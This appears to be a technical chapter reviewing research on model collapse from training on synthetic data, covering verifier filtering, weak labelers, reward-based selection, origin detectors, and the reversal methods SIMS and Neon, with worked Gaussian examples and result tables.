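KITE's noise is meant to counteract the drift toward highly probable text. At each step the method ranks all possible next tokens by probability q, so that the likeliest has rank r = 1, and samples from a distribution proportional to

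q · r^α, with α = 0.75.

If three tokens have probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 percent, the new probabilities are about 82, 9 and 8 percent. Like raising the temperature, this changes the generator itself.

The adjustment can be drastic for low-ranked tokens. A token ranked 10,000th has its weight multiplied by 1,000. If tokens around that rank had a combined probability of 0.1 percent, and nearly all the rest belonged to the likeliest token, the noise would raise their share to about half. Some of the resulting questions could be nonsense, so the later selection step may be important.

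The noise contributed little on its own. For Llama-3-8B, removing it lowered the average score from 45.2 to 44.9, the smallest drop of any change that Luo and colleagues tested. Two of the four test scores did not change, and a third, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell by the equivalent of two problems. Removing the focus on missing skills instead lowered the average to 43.2.

The method looked more useful when Llama-3-8B was retrained repeatedly on Wikipedia-style text. With ordinary sampling at temperature 1, test perplexity rose in every round from the first model to the fifth. When KITE was used without its focus on missing skills, test perplexity stayed roughly level, and the generated text covered a wider range of perplexities, closer to that of human writing. Because KITE used both noise and selection here, the comparison does not show how much the noise contributed.

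To explain why noise might help, Luo and colleagues analyse linear regression on training inputs whose covariance matrix Σ_train differs from the target's, Σ. With T examples, d coefficients and noise variance σ², the expected error is

σ²/(T−d−1) · tr(Σ Σ_train⁻¹),

where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. If the training inputs have half the target's variance in some direction, that direction contributes twice as much error. This explains why narrow synthetic data are harmful, but it gives no guide to how much noise to add. In the formula, wider inputs always reduce the error, because it assumes that the labels remain correct however strange the inputs become.

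## Filtering samples with a verifier

Accepting or rejecting a synthetic sample takes less knowledge than repairing it, since many people can spot a wrong answer to a question they could not answer themselves. Yes-or-no decisions are also easy to collect. Yi and colleagues analyse how much these decisions can improve a model when the verifier is partly wrong.

### One round of filtering

Their setting is linear regression. Each output y is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and the model has to learn the coefficients θ*. The verifier has its own estimate of them, θ_c, and accepts a synthetic point if

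|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The constant σ_c allows for noise, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The developer sees which points pass, but not θ_c or r. The first model trains on real data, and every later model trains only on accepted synthetic points.

Yi and colleagues arrange the synthetic inputs along perpendicular directions, which splits the problem into separate estimates of a mean. In the one-dimensional version, the developer averages n real points to get x̄ and draws synthetic points from a Gaussian with mean x̄ and variance σ². The verifier rejects synthetic points more than h standard deviations from its centre c. The new estimate is the average of the n₁ accepted points.

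Suppose c is the true mean and x̄ is too high by a small amount d. More synthetic points then exceed the upper cut-off than fall below the lower one, so the filter removes part of the error. The mean of the accepted points is too high by only about v·d, where v is their variance divided by σ². The value of v is 0.77 with cut-offs at two standard deviations and 0.29 with cut-offs at one.

Leaving out a small cross term, the expected squared error of the new estimate, divided by σ², is approximately

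v/n₁ + v²/n + B².

Yi and colleagues call the first term synthetic variance. It comes from the random draw of synthetic points and vanishes as n₁ grows. The second, verification variance, is the remaining sampling error from the real data. The third is the square of the verification bias B. If c differs from the true mean, the filter removes more samples from one side than the other, so it would shift the average even of samples from the target. B is the size of that shift in standard deviations.

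The real data alone give an error of 1/n, so one round helps if the reduction from 1/n to v²/n exceeds the other two terms. The table gives squared errors in thousandths for n = 100, n₁ = 1,000 and σ = 1.

| | Centre correct | Off by 0.1 | Off by 0.2 | Off by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One round, cut-offs at 2 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| One round, cut-offs at 1 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 46.6 |
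| Many rounds, cut-offs at 2 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 41.9 | 91.9 |
| Many rounds, cut-offs at 1 | 0.3 | 10.3 | 40.3 | 90.3 |

A strict verifier works much better than a lenient one when its centre is right, but much worse when the centre is off by 0.2 or more. The lenient verifier is safer for a single round because it changes the estimate less.

### Why many rounds lead to the verifier's estimate

Each round multiplies the distance between the model's mean and the verifier's centre, c, by about v, which is always below 1. No new real data arrive after the first round, so the influence of the original data fades and the model's mean converges to c, whether or not c equals the true mean.

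A stricter filter moves the model's mean toward c faster. With cut-offs at one standard deviation, a single round removes 71 percent of the distance. At two standard deviations, halving the distance takes about three rounds, and at three it takes about 26. The cut-offs are symmetric around c in every case, so the mean stops moving only when it reaches c. In a loop without real data, mixing in a reference centred at c would move the mean as fast as the one-standard-deviation filter if the correction strength γ were about 2.4, and as fast as the two-standard-deviation filter if γ were about 0.3.

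Errors can therefore fall and then rise. If the centre is off by 0.1 and the cut-offs are at two standard deviations, the error is 7.2 after one round and 6.4 after two, compared with 10 for the real data. It then rises, passing 10 in about the ninth round and ending at 11.9. As with a biased reference model, the long-run error can be lower than the real-data error only if the bias is smaller than about one standard error of the real average, which is 0.1 here.

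Yi and colleagues prove the general result for regression. Apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the squared distance to θ_c by at most ρ², where ρ is below 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. Without a verifier, ρ is 1, so larger samples can limit the error but cannot move the model toward any particular value. Even a perfect verifier with unlimited synthetic samples needs several rounds, because the term v²/n remains after the first.

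The verifier has to reject values that are too low as well as values that are too high. If it rejects only those that are too high, the estimate cannot settle, and Yi and colleagues prove that the mean keeps reaching ever lower values. The earlier correction that raised sunken feet but left floating ones alone was similarly one-sided.

The analysis also treats the variance as known, so it doesn't show that filtering can keep shrinking the variance even when the mean converges to the correct value. Suppose the centre is correct, the cut-offs stay two of the target's standard deviations on either side of it, and the model refits its variance to the accepted points each round. With unlimited samples, the model's variance would be 77 percent of the target's after one round and 43 percent after ten.

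### Regressions, digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation with eight coefficients, all equal to 1, and 100 real and 800 synthetic points, varying the verifier's bias and strictness. One round of retraining reduced the error when the bias was small and increased it when the bias was large, and the boundary between these outcomes was close to the predicted one. They then ran 60 rounds with a verifier whose centre was at distance 1 from the true coefficients, while the synthetic sample grew from 100 to 5,500 points. The estimates converged to the verifier's centre, and converged faster when the verifier was stricter. The results were qualitatively the same with random inputs and with differently shaped acceptance regions.

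The experiment on handwritten digits used a variational autoencoder, a model that decodes random numbers into images, trained on 500 real images. The verifier was a network trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the verifier kept the top-scoring tenth of the generated images of each digit, and the autoencoder was retrained on those. Selecting separately for each digit stopped the easy digits from crowding out the difficult ones.

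With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, FID quickly improved on the first-generation model's score, then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. Retraining without filtering severely degraded the model. An autoencoder trained directly on the same 60,000 images did better than filtering, scoring 17.56, so filtering with this verifier is mainly useful to someone who can query it but has no access to its training data.

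Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, which levelled off early or turned into losses. When the starting autoencoder had itself been trained on all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID, as one would expect when the verifier adds no new information.

FID also failed to show a decline in how well the model fit real digits. Yi and colleagues tracked a loss based on a standard bound on the probability the model assigns to unseen real digits (lower is better). In runs of 50 rounds, this loss fell for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then rose, while FID kept improving. Adding more synthetic images each round sped up the early gains, but the loss ended at about 111 whether the developer added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000, compared with 92 for the autoencoder trained on all the real images. The digits became sharper while the model assigned less probability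 to real ones, probably because the verifier disproportionately rejected unusual handwriting.

The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M to summarise news articles. After fine-tuning on an eighth of the human-written summaries, the model summarised the training articles, and the verifier kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Over 15 rounds, the test score rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining fluctuated around the starting score. But this verifier needs the human summaries, and a developer who has them could train on them directly. Yi and colleagues do not report that baseline. The experiment shows that selection can pass information to the model, but it provides little evidence about verifiers that have to judge a summary without a human-written one for comparison.

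### A sharp threshold for wrong labels

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for classification. A generator labels examples from two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. The verifier accepts a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Among the accepted examples, correct and wrong labels then occur in the ratio (1−p)φ to pψ, so the correct ones are in the majority if

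p < p*, where p* = φ/(φ+ψ).

With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the accepted examples is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below the threshold p*, and predicts the opposite of every correct label if it is above. Without a verifier, p* is one half. If the verifier accepts 80 percent of correct labels and 20 percent of wrong ones, p* rises to 0.8, so a classifier could still be perfectly accurate when the generator is wrong 75 percent of the time.

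In the regression analysis, the error changes smoothly with the verifier's bias, because any imbalance among the accepted samples slightly shifts the estimated mean. A classifier only has to get the majority right, and with unlimited data the rest averages out. Yi and colleagues object that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores how a real generator's errors depend on its inputs. Their model seems closer to image or text generation, where even a small shift in frequencies counts as an error.

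The threshold is less sharp with finite data. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, the verifier was a linear classifier whose direction was 15 degrees from the true one. Training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more, so the best amount of synthetic data can depend on the verifier's quality.

They also trained a network to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, which a program can check. Training on 10 million unverified answers gave a worse model than the generator, which had learned from only 200,000 correct ones. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They then tried noisy verifiers that accepted every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. At 10 million examples, the new model outperformed the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which means accepting roughly half of the wrong answers.

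A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model from Meta, to summarise news, and had Llama-3 select the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself, but its selections were about as useful as random ones, and Llama-2's own selections worked better. A version of p* for graded scores predicted this ordering before any retraining. Calculating it requires some examples with known answers, but takes far less compute than training a model to test the verifier.

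### Outside answers to the hardest questions

Filtering cannot supply answers that the model never produces, so *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds a second source of answers. In each round, the model answers every question k times, and an exact checker keeps a correct answer if there is one. The remaining questions go to a "weak labeler", which has to answer only a share β of them correctly. All its answers join the training set unchecked, with a fixed total weight.

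Fewer questions remain unsolved after each round, so each one gets a larger share of that fixed weight. When the labeler answers one correctly, the new answer outweighs the earlier wrong ones enough for the next model to repeat it with probability at least β. With enough attempts, that model is likely to produce a correct answer, which the checker accepts, and correct answers to the question then keep accumulating.

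Amin and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches any desired accuracy on the given questions, however small β is, but it can take many attempts. With 7,000 questions, a labeler that is right a tenth of the time, weak answers with a total weight of 0.05 and a target accuracy of 95 percent, the guarantee requires 58 rounds with 170 answers per question in each round.

The theorem assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes, which is why the model converges to correct answers rather than to the verifier's errors. It also assumes that the model exactly reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data, and it does not cover new questions.

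The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table gives test accuracy in percent, measured after five rounds for the retrained models.

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| Model's answers, unfiltered | 15.3 | 19.4 |
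| Model's correct answers only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Correct answers, plus weak data on failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Correct answers, plus weak data on random problems | 42.0 | 33.4 |

Filtering alone matched training on human solutions in mathematics and beat it in programming, even though the verifier used only final answers or test cases. These results are much better than those for digits, but the goals differ. The digit generator had to draw each digit in varied styles, whereas a model could score perfectly here while solving every problem the same way.

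Weak data added another 7.5 points in mathematics but made no clear difference in programming, which had only 374 training problems. However, the weak labeler in these runs was the original Gemma model, which made 56,000 attempts per round at the mathematics problems. The researchers used the answer key to select its correct solutions whenever it found any. A weaker version, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, still reached 43.8 percent in mathematics. The gain therefore came from making more attempts at hard problems and checking the results. The experiments did not include a human labeler.

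### Selection by reward

Many verifiers rank samples by how good they are, instead of accepting everything close enough to a centre. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, the model offers K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r is the reward. When K is large, retraining on the chosen samples turns the model's density p_t into

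p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·e^{r(x)} / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, the original density has been multiplied by e^{t·r(x)}. If two kinds of image start out equally common and have rewards of 1 and 0, the preferred kind makes up 73 percent of the output after one round and 99.3 percent after five.

This weighting has the same form as the exponential weights used to match known averages, but it keeps accumulating for as long as rewards differ, whereas those weights stop changing once the averages are right. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of such selection are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training models toward outputs people prefer, with a penalty of strength 1/t for departing from the original model. As the rounds go on, the penalty fades, and in the end only the samples with the highest reward remain,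 in the proportions the original model gave them.

Filtering can change the balance between categories even when the reward doesn't favour any category explicitly. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever that label was. The model generated 50,000 images in each round and retrained on the 2,500 selected. The frequencies of the ten classes grew steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When the training set also included two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

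Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on the drift when the reference data come from the first model's distribution. If λ, the number of selected samples per reference sample, is below 1/(K−1), the KL divergence from the model to the reference never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K−1)). With two candidates and λ = 0.5, the limit is 0.69. The image generator Midjourney offers four candidates per request, and one public dataset contains only the images that users chose to enlarge. With four candidates, the limit holds only if more than three quarters of the training data come from the reference.

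Filtering can also eliminate diversity when nobody intends to favour particular kinds of sample. Qiao and colleagues consider a hospital that acts as the verifier, keeping the synthetic records closest to those of its own patients, who are only part of the population. They prove that the model's mean then moves to the verifier's target and its variance goes to zero. This happens even if the training set accumulates all earlier data, although accumulation preserves nearly all of the variance when samples are not filtered.

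The decline follows a power law, so it is fast at first and then slow. In one dimension, suppose the pool is already centred on the verifier's target and the batches are very large. If the verifier keeps the half of each batch nearest the target, about 2 percent of the variance remains after 100 rounds. If it rejects only the most distant tenth, about 20 percent remains. Qiao and colleagues partly address this by building a shared reference from several institutions' data without pooling the raw records, and they report that it slows the loss of diversity.

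### Filtering by quality or by origin

Developers already use accept-or-reject filters to build training sets. Yi and colleagues cite the pipeline behind DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, as an example. Amin and colleagues, most of them at Google, present their algorithm as a model of developers' ad hoc methods. In *Synthetic data is more useful than you think*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, the researcher Pablo Villalobos argues that existing filters for spam and low-quality pages in web text should also remove low-quality AI text.

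That is plausible for incoherent pages, but retrained language models also drift toward fluent, highly typical text. Nothing in a single page of such text would lead a quality filter to reject it. A filter that selects by origin would reject it, along with all other synthetic text, good or bad.

*From Collapse to Improvement* works out what filtering by origin does to the token model with a pooled training set. Suppose a share α of the pool is real, and a detector wrongly discards a share e₁ of the real examples and wrongly keeps a share e₂ of the synthetic ones. The detector then keeps a share

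α(1−e₁) + (1−α)e₂

of the pool, and the real share of what it keeps is α(1−e₁) divided by this number. With α = 0.1 and both error rates at 0.2, the detector keeps 0.08 + 0.18, or 26 percent of the data, and the real share triples to 31 percent.

The same recursion gives the long-run error for the smaller but cleaner training set. The table shows this error as a multiple of the error from training on 100 real examples.

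| Pool in each round | Detector | Examples kept | Real share | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 100 | 10% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 percent errors | 26 | 31% | 7.1 |
| 100 | Perfect | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 385 | None | 385 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 385 | 20 percent errors | 100 | 31% | 1.9 |

Filtering raises the error by about 40 percent, and a perfect detector doubles it, because both discard information that the synthetic examples carry from earlier real data. Without filtering, the model is about as accurate as one trained on 20 real examples, although each round includes only ten. A perfect detector removes all the synthetic examples, so the model is trained on only the ten real ones.

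Filtering looks better when the developer is limited by how much they can train on rather than by how much data they have. If they have 385 examples but can train on only 100, filtering gives an error of 1.9, compared with 5.0 for a random 100. Training on all 385 would give a lower error than either.

The calculation also assumes that the model's only errors come from finite samples. A small systematic error is enough to reverse the result. Suppose we are estimating a mean and the sampler shifts every synthetic point by b, as in the earlier loop with a lasting bias. In the long run, the model's mean is off by 9b when 10 percent of the data is real and by 2.25b when 31 percent is. With a pool of 100, filtering gives the lower error when b exceeds about 0.017 standard deviations. Image models that blur their samples slightly in every round may well exceed that threshold, so a detector could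 help them even though it would harm an unbiased loop.

A detector may also be unable to achieve error rates as low as 20 percent. The two rates must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the target and the model, so no detector can achieve 20 percent on both unless that distance is at least 0.6. If the distance is only 0.1, a detector that discards 20 percent of the real examples must keep at least 70 percent of the synthetic ones. The real share then rises only from 10 to 11 percent, while the developer loses 29 percent of the data. Long documents are easier to classify than single tokens because small differences add up over many words.

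The formulas in *From Collapse to Improvement* assume that the detector's mistakes do not depend on what an example contains. A real detector may more often mistake certain kinds of human writing, such as formulaic reports or the prose of second-language writers, for machine output. Filtering by origin would then introduce a new bias by making such writing rarer in the next training set.

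## Whether a model's own samples can supply the correction

So far, every corrector has relied on something besides the model itself, such as a reference model, an official total, a physics simulator or a verifier. A developer who has none of these can still generate as many samples as they like, and some researchers have improved image models using little else. This is surprising, because a short argument seems to rule it out:

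1. Synthetic samples depend on the target only through the real data that trained the model.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the distribution the data came from. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
3. A more accurate model needs more information about the target.

It would follow that any improvement has to come from outside the loop, for example from fresh real data or a verifier.

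The earlier result from *From Collapse to Improvement*, that training only on generated tokens never lowers the expected error below the first model's, is a version of this. To see why, suppose the first model copies the token frequencies p̂ of a real sample, and the second copies the frequencies p̃ of a sample from the first. On average p̃ equals p̂, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their squares add:

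E‖p̃ − p‖² = E‖p̂ − p‖² + E‖p̃ − p̂‖².

Drawing more synthetic samples shrinks only the last term.

He and colleagues compare synthetic training data with the bootstrap, in which statisticians resample their data, or draw from a model fitted to them, and repeat the analysis. Statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. Adding the resampled points to the dataset would not make the estimate more accurate, because they contain no information beyond what is in the original points. In the golden-ratio loop, synthetic data helped because they carried information from earlier real batches that the developer had deleted.

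### What the argument leaves open

The first two premises hold in any loop that is really closed. The third is false, because accuracy also depends on how well the model uses the information it has.

Synthetic samples can never achieve a lower expected squared error than the best possible use of the real data. If an estimate that uses synthetic samples is averaged over all the synthetic samples that might have been drawn, the result depends only on the real data, and its expected squared error is no larger than the original estimate's. But the first model may fall far short of the best possible use of the real data, and then its own samples could help to improve it.

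A model's own samples may also supply the correction if the sampler distorts the model's distribution. Correcting that distortion improves the samples without any new knowledge of the target, and developers usually judge a model by its samples.

### Steering away from a retrained model

In the earlier example of a single harmful round, Alemohammad and colleagues deliberately damaged an image model by fine-tuning it on 1.5 million of its own images, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 6.07. Their method, SIMS, compares the damaged model with the original and steers generation in the direction opposite to the damage.

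A diffusion model generates an image by following its score function, which estimates the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest. Let s_r be the score function of the base model, trained on real images, and s_s that of the model fine-tuned on synthetic ones. At noise level t, SIMS uses

s(x, t) = s_r(x, t) − ω(s_s(x, t) − s_r(x, t)) = (1+ω)s_r(x, t) − ω s_s(x, t).

The guidance strength ω controls how far generation moves away from the fine-tuned model. At ω = 0, SIMS is the base model, and at ω = −1 it would be the fine-tuned one. With ω = 0.7, the FID on ImageNet-512, a collection of 512-pixel photographs in 1,000 classes, was 1.73. SIMS reduced the FID by a third using the same synthetic images that had earlier more than doubled it. Both networks have to run at every step, which doubles the computation needed for sampling.

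A Gaussian example shows why the strength matters. Suppose the target has variance 1, the base model has variance 0.8, and fine-tuning shrinks it by another fifth, to 0.64. The score of a centred Gaussian is −x divided by its variance, so if we ignore the noise that diffusion adds, SIMS produces a Gaussian with variance

1 / ((1+ω)/0.8 − ω/0.64).

The variance is exactly 1 at ω = 0.8. At ω = 2 it is 1.6, which is further from the target than the base model's variance, and at ω = 4 the formula no longer describes a distribution.

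Alemohammad and colleagues also tested SIMS over 100 generations, but only on a two-dimensional Gaussian. In each generation, they trained a small diffusion model on the same 1,000 real points plus synthetic points from the previous generation. The table gives the long-run Wasserstein distance from the target as a multiple of the first generation's, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Synthetic points per round | Ordinary retraining | SIMS at the best ω |
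|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 0.996 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.013 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.078 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.204 |

SIMS prevented nearly all of the damage, but the error still rose unless the synthetic points numbered about an eighth of the real ones. The best ω, around 3, was chosen using the true distance. In ordinary retraining with equal numbers of real and synthetic points, finite samples alone would raise the squared error of a mean by only a third. The error was nearly seven times as large, which suggests that the network or its sampler made the same mistakes in every round.

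That would explain why SIMS worked. Extrapolation assumes that retraining a model on its own samples repeats the error the model made in learning the target. Systematic errors can repeat, but the random error in the second round is independent of the random error in the first, so reversing it only adds noise.

### Reversing the weights

Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2026), in *Neon*, apply the same idea to the model's parameters. They fine-tune a base model with parameters θ_r briefly on its own samples, which gives θ_s, and then compute

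θ_Neon = θ_r − ω(θ_s − θ_r) = (1+ω)θ_r − ωθ_s.

(They write w for ω.) The method produces a single network, so sampling takes no more compute than before. It also works for models without a score function, including autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. The table gives some of the FID results, with the extra compute shown relative to training the base model.

| Base model | Images | FID before | FID after | Synthetic images | Extra compute |
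|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-VP (diffusion) | CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 6,000 | 1.75% |
| EDM-VP (diffusion) | Faces | 2.39 | 1.12 | 18,000 | 0.85% |
| Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | 3.50 | 2.32 | 25,000 | 3.2% |
| VAR-d16 (autoregressive) | ImageNet-256 | 3.30 | 2.01 | 750,000 | 0.64% |
| xAR-L (autoregressive) | ImageNet-256 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 750,000 | 0.36% |

The last result was a record for that dataset, and 1,000 synthetic images were enough to reach 1.05. On CIFAR-10, precision fell steadily as ω increased, while recall rose and then fell, peaking close to the ω with the lowest FID. The reversed model therefore produced more varied but somewhat less realistic images, the opposite of what happens in a collapsing loop.

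In another experiment, a model trained on 30,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images reached an FID of 1.87 after reversal, almost as good as the 1.85 of a model trained on all 50,000 without reversal. Reversal also improves models trained on the full dataset, so the extra 20,000 images are still useful. The comparison shows only that ordinary training on the smaller set fell short of the accuracy those images allow by about as much as the extra images would add. It doesn't show that reversal created the information in the missing images.

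Statisticians have long used the bootstrap in the same way. They refit a model to its own samples, measure the average change in an estimate, and subtract that change from the original estimate. This is reversal with ω = 1. In the simplest case of collapse, where the model is a Gaussian, refitting it to n samples multiplies the expected variance by (n−1)/n. Reversal, averaged over many synthetic datasets, therefore multiplies the original variance estimate by 1 + ω/n.

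With ten real points, the expected KL divergence from the target to the fitted Gaussian is 0.175. Reversal lowers it to 0.152 at ω = 1 and to 0.116 at the best strength, ω ≈ 5.7. Reversal adds no information about the target, and multiplying the fitted variance by a constant would give the same result. The wider Gaussian does better because maximum likelihood makes the original too narrow for predicting new data. But the best correction depends on how error is measured. Reversal with ω = 1 raises the squared error of the variance estimate from 0.19σ⁴ to 0.22σ⁴.

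### Too narrow or too wide

Alemohammad and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Most samplers are mode-seeking, which means they favour outputs that already have high density under the model. Training on such samples exaggerates this preference, and reversing the training should undo it.

Formally, they compare two gradients at the base model: r_d, the gradient of the average loss on real data, and r_s, the gradient of the average loss on synthetic data. Fine-tuning moves the parameters against r_s, so reversal moves them along it. If the optimiser rescales gradients by a positive-definite matrix P, a small reversal reduces the loss on real data exactly when

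⟨r_d, P r_s⟩ < 0.

A change to the model that lowers its loss on synthetic samples must raise its loss on real data. One theorem in *Neon* proves that this holds near the best model if the sampler's bias points against the model's error. A second theorem is meant to show that a mode-seeking sampler's bias always points that way.

In *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, Goyal and Yadav (2026) give a counterexample to the second theorem. Let the target be a Gaussian with variance 1 and the model a Gaussian with the same mean and variance v. Sampling at a temperature T below 1 is mode-seeking, meaning it favors likely outputs, and gives samples with variance Tv. Training on them makes the model narrower, so reversal makes it wider. This helps if v is below 1 and hurts if v is above 1. The sampler behaves identically in both cases, so knowing that it is mode-seeking is not enough to determine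 whether reversal helps.

They also locate the mistake in the proof. Near the best model p_best, the log-density of the current model p_model is approximately

log p_model(x) ≈ log p_best(x) + B(x),

where B(x) is the small change caused by the model's error. A mode-seeking sampler gives more weight to points where log p_model(x) is high. The proof treats this weight as if it increased with B(x) alone, although log p_best(x) usually varies far more from point to point. In a Gaussian that is slightly too wide, B is largest in the tails, while the sampler gives the most weight to the centre. The two therefore vary in opposite directions, and the inequality on which the proof depends has the wrong sign.

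This counterexample works for models arbitrarily close to the target, and Goyal and Yadav show that it also applies to the loss used to train diffusion models. The second theorem is therefore false as stated. The counterexample doesn't affect the first theorem or the experiments, but whether the sampler's bias opposes the model's error must be shown in each case.

For a sampler that lowers the temperature, Goyal and Yadav prove that the gradient of the synthetic loss is a positive multiple of the gradient of the model's Rényi entropy, a measure of spread similar to ordinary entropy. Self-training therefore reduces the spread to first order and reversal increases it, regardless of the target. This direction contains no information about errors that don't affect the spread, so if a Gaussian has the wrong mean, reversal leaves the mean unchanged.

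### The trace criterion

For a Gaussian in d dimensions, Goyal and Yadav work out when more spread is an improvement. Suppose the model has covariance Σ, the target has covariance Σ*, and both have mean zero. Widening the model slightly by the same factor in every direction improves the average log-likelihood of real data if and only if

tr(Σ⁻¹Σ*) > d.

Dividing by d makes the left side the average ratio of the target's variance to the model's variance along the model's principal directions. Widening helps if that average is above 1.

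Directions in which the model is too narrow count heavily in this average. If the target has variance 1 in two directions and the model has variances of 0.5 and 3, the ratios of target to model variance are 2 and 1/3, and their average is 1.17. Widening the model therefore improves the likelihood, even though its average variance of 1.75 exceeds the target's.

The same effect appears when a model is fitted to few samples relative to the number of dimensions. Take a target with variance 1 in every direction and a model that uses the covariance of n real points. By chance, some directions come out too narrow and others too wide. The variances are right on average, but their reciprocals are too large on average, for the same reason that the ratios above averaged more than 1. As d and n grow together, with d smaller than n, the average ratio approaches

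1/(1 − d/n).

With 100 points, this formula gives 1.11 in ten dimensions and 2 in fifty. The probability that the criterion favours widening then approaches one. If the number of dimensions stays fixed while n grows, that probability approaches one half, and a developer cannot tell the direction of a particular model's error from theory alone.

This gives a sound reason to expect reversal to correct some high-dimensional models, but the advantage is fragile. It disappears once smoothing the model, or any other change, adds a variance h² greater than (d/n)/(1 + d/n) in every direction. With 100 points in ten dimensions, this threshold is only 0.09.

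The criterion also concerns likelihood, while the evidence for Neon is FID scores. In this example, widening every direction by the same factor would increase the Wasserstein-2 distance, on which FID is based, because the harm in directions that are already too wide outweighs the benefit in the narrow ones. In the Gaussian example that Alemohammad and colleagues analyse, however, reversing a plain gradient step adds a small multiple of Σ⁻¹ to the covariance, so the narrowest directions gain the most variance. For a target with equal variances, a small step of this kind improves both likelihood and Wasserstein-2 distance.

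### Correcting the model or compensating for the sampler

A model's samples can improve even when the model itself has become worse. Goyal and Yadav call this sampler compensation and distinguish it from model correction, which brings the model's own distribution closer to the target.

The Gaussian with a low-temperature sampler can show either. Suppose the target has variance 1 and the developer always samples at temperature 0.8.

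| Model's variance | Variance of its samples | Effect of slight reversal on the model | Effect on the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | Better | Better |
| 1.1 | 0.88 | Worse | Better |
| 1.3 | 1.04 | Worse | Worse |

In the middle row, the model is too wide but its samples are too narrow. Widening the model to a variance of 1.25 would fully correct the samples but more than double the model's error in variance. That larger error is harmless if the developer never changes the sampler, but it would do damage if they later raised the temperature to 1 or used the model to calculate probabilities.

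Sampler compensation is consistent with the argument that a model's samples contain no new information about the target. The developer needs no real data to measure how the sampler distorts the model, and could often fix the sampler directly, for example by changing the temperature or using more steps.

Goyal and Yadav tested both effects on small diffusion models of two-dimensional data. In the first experiment, they trained 30 pairs of models, each pair on the same points. They shrank the points for the narrow model to give 0.8 times the target's covariance, and stretched them for the wide model to give 1.2 times. They then fine-tuned each model on its own samples, generated with the score multiplied by 1.1, which concentrates the output. The ratio in the trace criterion averaged 1.29 for the narrow models and 0.86 for the wide ones. Reversal improved all 30 narrow models and harmed all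 30 wide ones, as measured by both the KL divergence computed from means and covariances and the loss on unseen data.

The second experiment used models trained on 30,000 unaltered points, with 30 models trained on a Gaussian and 30 on a distribution with two peaks. With the same concentrating sampler, reversal improved the samples of every model. Goyal and Yadav then ran the networks through a neutral sampler with 2,000 steps, whose output approximates the distribution each model has learned. Reversal made this output worse on two measures of distance for 16 or 17 of the 30 models in each group, depending on the setting. Sampler compensation is therefore common even in models that were not deliberately made too wide, although the experiment did not establish that reversal harms the learned distribution on average.

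A third experiment varied only the sampler used for evaluation. The 30 models had learned from data with 1.08 times the target's covariance, so their distributions were slightly too wide. With a coarse sampler of 10 steps, which narrows the output, reversal appeared to help every model. With 980 steps it harmed every model, and the two effects balanced at about 50 steps. Reversal also worsened the loss on unseen data, which involves no sampler, for all 30 models. A developer who used only the coarse sampler would have wrongly concluded that reversal had corrected the models.

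### Which of the two improves image models

These experiments used toy data, some of it deliberately distorted, so they show that sampler compensation can happen but not how much it contributes to the image results. The published FID scores cannot be used to determine that contribution, because they measure only the samples.

Some of the results suggest that the sampler plays a large part. VAR-d16 uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested class and makes images more typical. Alemohammad and colleagues lowered the FID from 3.30 to 3.01 by tuning the reversal and the guidance separately, and to 2.01, with stronger guidance, by tuning them together. Most of the gain therefore came from adjusting the model and the sampler to each other.

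They also tested a model that can generate images in one, two, four or eight steps. They fine-tuned it on samples made with eight steps, and reversal lowered the FID at every setting, from 1.99 to 1.46 with eight steps and from 7.77 to 6.67 with one. This shows some robustness to using fewer steps, but testing with more steps would be more informative, since the apparent benefit in Goyal and Yadav's experiment disappeared with finer sampling. Measuring the loss on unseen images before and after reversal would be a better test.

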